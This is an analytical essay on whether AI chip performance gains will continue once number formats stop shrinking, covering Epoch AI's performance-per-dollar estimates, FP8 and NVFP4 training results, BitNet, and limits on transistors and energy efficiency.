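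Using this measure, Epoch AI reported in 2026 that the average dollar spent on AI chips had bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. The estimate covers 24 chips, weighted by sales, so rarely used chips have little influence. It suggests that AI hardware was still improving quickly even without the usual gain from fewer bits.

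But the 49% does include some gain from FP4. Epoch estimates that the GB300, a version of Blackwell Ultra, has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100. The P100's TPP is about 19 × 16 = 304, so the GB300's must be about 60,000. The GB300's FP4 speed of 15,000 trillion operations per second, times 4 bits, gives 60,000, while its FP8 and tensor-FP16 speeds both give only 40,000. FP4 gives a higher TPP because it is three times as fast as FP8 on this chip, and TPP cancels only a doubling.

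The figure used for the GB300 matters because the chip made up more than half of the spending in Epoch's data by the end of 2025. Fitting a trend to Epoch's quarterly figures reproduces the 49%, but counting the GB300 at 40,000 instead of 60,000 lowers the result to about 40% a year.

Prices and the mix of chips also affect the result. Epoch assumes the price of an H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, which alone raises its performance per dollar by 15%. Google's TPU v6e offers almost six times the H100's performance per dollar, but Epoch prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, without the large margin that Nvidia charges its customers. When Google buys more TPUs, average performance per dollar rises even if no chip has improved.

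Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. The 49% figure therefore depends largely on one change of chip generation, and three years of data is too little to tell whether it is a lasting trend.

Comparing the P100 with the GB300 covers a longer period but leaves out prices. From FP32 on the P100 to FP4 on the GB300, peak throughput rose from 9.3 trillion to 15,000 trillion operations per second, or about 1,600x. Cutting the numbers from 32 bits to 4 accounts for 8x if each halving doubles the speed, and the increase in TPP accounts for the remaining 200x. On a log scale, shorter numbers account for 28% of the gain, or 34% if the extra 1.5x from FP4 is included in their contribution.

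## Whether lower precision will keep adding performance

Nvidia added fast 16-bit floating-point arithmetic to its GPUs in 2016 and 4-bit floating-point arithmetic in 2024. Designers can't cut another 12 bits, because only 4 are left. Any further gain from lower precision depends on how much shorter number formats can get and on whether developers can use the short formats that chips already offer.

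### Epoch's expectations since 2023

In its 2023 hardware study, Epoch AI found it difficult to predict future number formats precisely. It first gave a date in *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025), predicting that FP8 would likely become the training standard by around 2028. It added that 4-bit training might follow, although keeping it stable remained a challenge. In its November 2026 overview of AI chips, Epoch wrote that most of the easy gains appeared to be over by 2025, and that common formats had already shrunk to 8 or 4 bits, with "little or no room to shrink further".

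The 2025 forecast and the 2026 statement are compatible because a new format raises a chip's peak throughput as soon as the chip comes out, but developers may need years to learn to train with it. Nvidia's H100 offered FP8 in 2022, six years before Epoch expects FP8 to be the standard. The gain appears in Epoch's hardware trends in 2022, but most developers get it later. Lower precision could therefore keep speeding up training runs for some years after it stops raising peak throughput.

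The 2028 date is based on how quickly developers adopted 16-bit formats. Epoch started with 837 notable models from 2008 to 2025 and used a script to collect passages about number formats from their technical reports and code. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, then used these passages to classify the training format, with a result for 272 models. FP16 and BF16 each reached 50% adoption after about three years and became the default within five. Epoch also labelled 194 cases by hand and found 8 errors (4%) in the script's results.

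The models missing from the data are a bigger problem than the errors. Developers of many recent high-profile models publish little about their training, and Epoch notes that early adopters of a format tend to be near the frontier. The data may therefore make FP8 adoption look later than it was. In September 2025, four months after Epoch's forecast, Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* already described FP8 training as widely adopted, though Nvidia has an interest in saying so because it sells FP8 hardware. FP16 and BF16 are also a narrow basis for a forecast, since both use 16 bits and their adoption doesn't show how readily developers accept 8 or 4.

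### How many halvings are left

If each halving of precision doubles throughput, the three halvings from 32 bits to 4 give an 8x gain, equal to 6.9 years of FP32 progress. The single halving from 8 bits to 4 is equal to 2.3 years. Only the steps to 2 bits and 1 bit remain, and under the same assumption they would together multiply throughput by at most 4. Nvidia's floating-point formats went from 16 bits to 4 in eight years, so at the same pace its chips would reach 2 bits in 2028 and 1 bit in 2032.

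Scale factors reduce the gain from going below 4 bits. Nvidia's NVFP4 format gives every block of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, so each number takes up 4.5 bits. With the same scale factors, a 2-bit number would take up 2.5 bits and a 1-bit number 1.5. Going from 4 bits to 1 would then cut the data a chip has to move by a factor of 3 instead of 4.

The halving rule doesn't always hold for individual chips. Nvidia gives these speeds relative to BF16 on the original Blackwell chip (GB200) and on Blackwell Ultra (GB300):

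| Format | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 2x | 2x |
| FP6 | 2x | 2x |
| FP4 | 4x | 6x |

FP6 runs no faster than FP8 on either GB200 or GB300. FP4 is twice as fast as FP8 on GB200 and three times as fast on GB300. Both chips use 4-bit numbers for FP4, so the additional 1.5x must come from the chip's design, namely the rebuilt tensor cores that also made INT8 so slow. The 1.5x equals another 1.3 years of FP32 progress, but it would be hard to repeat in the same way because Nvidia has little INT8 speed left to give up.

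### Training with 8-bit numbers

A faster, lower-precision format helps training only if the resulting model is about as good as the same model trained at higher precision. Researchers usually check this by comparing the two models' losses, which measure how badly each predicts the next token.

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which showed that FP8 works for training very large models. DeepSeek trained the 671-billion-parameter model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with most of the matrix multiplications in FP8. It kept several sensitive parts in higher-precision formats, including the attention operations and the output layer. In test runs that trained two smaller models on about 1 trillion tokens each, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 result.

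In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, from 2024, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues tried to work out the best precision for training. They fitted a formula to more than 465 training runs, with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters and up to 26 billion tokens. Shorter numbers act in this formula like a loss of parameters. For the weights alone it is

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

where N is the real number of parameters, P is the number of bits and γ is a constant that they estimated from the runs. Because of the exponential, going from 16 bits to 8 costs little, but each further bit costs more than the one before. Shorter numbers also make training cheaper, so a developer can spend the savings on a larger model. Weighing the two effects, the researchers put the best precision at about 7 or 8 bits.

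That result made 4-bit training look inefficient, but it assumes that halving the number of bits doubles the speed. On Blackwell Ultra, FP4 is three times as fast as FP8, which makes 4-bit training more attractive. Researchers have also found better ways to train with 4-bit numbers since then.

### Training with 4-bit numbers

Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in the 4-bit format NVFP4 and compared it with the same model trained in FP8. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The 4-bit model scored lower on coding, 56.67% against 59.52%, a difference Nvidia suspects may be noise.

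Nvidia kept much of the model at higher precision than 4 bits. Most of the arithmetic is in the linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights. Each needs three matrix multiplications in a training step, one to compute its output and two to compute gradients, which indicate how to change the weights. Nvidia ran all three in FP4 in most linear layers, but used BF16 for the 16% of linear layers it kept at higher precision, which were in the first two and last eight blocks. When every linear layer used FP4, training diverged, meaning the loss stopped falling and rose out of control. Attention, embeddings, normalization and the master copy of the weights stayed at 16 or 32 bits.

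Nvidia also had to limit rounding errors. A single very large value can set the scale factor for its whole block and push the other 15 numbers towards zero. A random Hadamard transform prevents this by mixing the numbers, which spreads the large value among them. For gradients, Nvidia used stochastic rounding, which picks one of the two nearest FP4 values at random. A gradient of 4.8 has a 40% chance of becoming 6 and a 60% chance of becoming 4, so the average is still 4.8. Rounding to the nearest value would always give 4, and such errors can build up over a long run.

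In 2026, Nvidia researchers used 4-bit training on a much larger model and tested which parts of the method matter. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the model, which has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) compared several recipes on two medium-sized models.

| Model | Tokens | Loss gap | Linear layers kept at higher precision |
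|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's 12B model (2025) | 10 trillion | just over 1.5% at the end, against FP8 | first two and last eight blocks |
| Nemotron-H, 8B | 1 trillion | under 1.2%, against BF16 | last 15% of the network |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, 30B | 1 trillion | under 0.81%, against BF16 | last 15% of the network |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550B | 20 trillion | under 0.4% on average, against short BF16 runs | last 16 of 108 layers, attention projections and some others |

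The gap for Nemotron 3 Ultra is not directly comparable to the others, because Nvidia measured it against copies of the 4-bit model rather than a second 550-billion-parameter model trained entirely in BF16. It took the copies after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched them to BF16 and trained them for another 74 billion tokens. At the end of these runs, the gaps were 0.33%, 0.34% and 0.03%. A model trained in BF16 from the start might have pulled further ahead. The 0.03% gap is especially hard to interpret because training diverged in both formats during that period. Switching to BF16 didn't stop the divergence, which suggests that 4-bit arithmetic wasn't what kept it going.

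Better recipes are narrowing the gap. On the 30-billion-parameter model, Agrusa and colleagues reduced it by 0.36 percentage points, or almost a third, compared with Nvidia's 2025 recipe. But they still needed the BF16 layers. When they used their improved recipe with every layer in 4 bits, training of the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after about 300 billion tokens, even though a close variant had worked on small models in shorter runs. They suspect that the last layers need more detail than FP4 can represent, which better rounding can't supply.

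*Dory1.0-4B* (2026) is a partial exception. It describes a small model trained entirely in NVFP4, including its first and last layers, for about 4.5 trillion tokens before training continued in BF16. The model's different architecture may be why this worked.

Average loss may also hide some of the damage. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) reports that models learn rare facts more slowly when they train in FP4. Such facts make up little of the training data, so a model could be noticeably worse at recalling them while its overall loss barely changed.

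### The speed that developers actually get

Keeping some layers in BF16 removes much of FP4's speed advantage. Suppose 15% of the matrix arithmetic on a GB200 stays in BF16 and the rest runs four times as fast in FP4. The run then takes 0.15 + 0.85/4 = 0.36 times as long as it would entirely in BF16. An all-FP8 run would take 0.5 times as long, so the FP4 run is only 1.4 times as fast as FP8, instead of twice as fast. That speedup equals about one year of FP32 progress rather than 2.3 years. On a GB300, the advantage over FP8 falls from 3x to 1.7x. Developers can recover part of the loss by running the BF16 layers in FP8 instead, which Nvidia also suggests.

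These figures cover only matrix multiplication. For training as a whole, *Dory1.0-4B* reports a speedup of about 20% over BF16. Peak throughput in FP4 is four to six times that of BF16, so speeding up only about a fifth of the original training time by that much would give the same result. More likely, a larger part ran in FP4 but fell well short of the peak, since the chip also has to convert numbers to FP4 and move data. A model this small is a poor guide to the largest training runs, where matrix multiplication usually takes up more of the time.

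### Formats below 4 bits

Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 2B4T, a 2025 model with 2 billion parameters, is evidence against a 4-bit minimum. Every weight in its linear layers is −1, 0 or 1, which requires about 1.58 bits (log₂ 3). Microsoft trained it on 4 trillion tokens and found that it performed about as well as similar-sized models with 16-bit weights.

BitNet's weights are all −1, 0 or 1, but the numbers they multiply still have 8 bits. Today's GPUs have no special circuits for that combination, so BitNet saves memory but doesn't use a faster peak rate. A chip built for it could do away with most multipliers, because it would only need to subtract, skip or add each number. Such a chip could bring a gain that Epoch's conclusion of "little or no room" doesn't account for. But a model with 2 billion parameters is a small test of this approach. In the experiments by Agrusa and colleagues, the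 ranking of 4-bit recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first.

Del Sozzo and colleagues share Epoch's doubts. They call it "implausible" that reductions in bit width could continue, and list lower precision among the short-term solutions that may soon yield diminishing returns. They add that models lose accuracy as the number of bits falls, and that converting numbers to short formats takes extra work. BitNet is some evidence against the accuracy argument, but not against the limit set by the number of bits.

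### Growth without shorter numbers

If precision stops falling, chips will have to get faster within a fixed number format. They have done so recently, but mainly on the tensor cores. From the H100 in 2022 to Blackwell Ultra in 2025, tensor-FP16 throughput rose 2.5-fold, about what a doubling time of 2.3 years predicts, while FP32 throughput rose by only 20%. Tensor cores can therefore keep getting faster at the same precision, as long as designers can give them more transistors.

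Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* examines how long the supply of transistors will keep growing. In its model, which is based on GPUs released up to 2021, smaller transistors and more cores account for almost all growth in FP32 throughput. Epoch assumed that transistors can't shrink below about 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of a silicon atom, and that a core needs a minimum number of transistors. In the median forecast, transistors stop shrinking around 2030 and the number of cores stops growing around 2033. Epoch expects FP32 throughput to level off between 2027 and 2035, at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion operations per second.

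Blackwell Ultra, at 80 trillion, is already close to the lower figure. The range leaves room for a further gain of 1.25x to 12.5x, which would take from less than one year to about eight years at the usual growth rate. The forecast leaves out tensor cores, so AI chips could keep improving even if FP32 performance plateaued. But tensor cores need transistors too, and would run into the same limit on miniaturization. Epoch's model doesn't account for stacking circuits in several layers, which could postpone that limit.

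Energy efficiency seems to have more room to improve. In *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the minimum energy a conventional chip needs to switch its transistors and send signals through its wires. They concluded that efficiency could still improve by 50 to 1,000 times. For 16-bit arithmetic, they gave even odds that progress would end before chips were about 200 times as efficient as the H100.

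It is uncertain how long a 200-fold gain in energy efficiency would take, partly because Epoch AI gives two inconsistent growth rates for leading chips. It says their efficiency grows by about 40% a year and doubles every 2.7 years, but 40% annual growth means doubling every 2.1 years. The gain would take about 16 years at the faster rate and 21 at the slower one, or longer if part of the past improvement came from lower numerical precision.

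Ho and colleagues also estimated that 4-bit arithmetic is limited to about 5 × 10^15 operations per joule, roughly 17 times the 16-bit limit. They assumed that energy use rises with the square of the number of bits, as the size of a multiplier does. Adders don't shrink as quickly as the number of bits falls, so the real energy advantage of very low precision is probably smaller.

Chips can also become more useful without faster arithmetic. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), Li estimated how much the world's capacity to run AI agents had increased. Total 8-bit compute grew 2.6x over the same period. That figure reflects both more chips and faster ones, but excludes any gain from moving from 8 bits to 4 because it counts only 8-bit compute.

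The remaining factor of about 1.8 is the growth in agent capacity per unit of 8-bit compute. Li's measure, introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Faster memory and better links can raise agents' output even when peak throughput stays the same. FP4 may also account for some of the 1.8x, since 4-bit weights take about half as long to read from memory as 8-bit ones.
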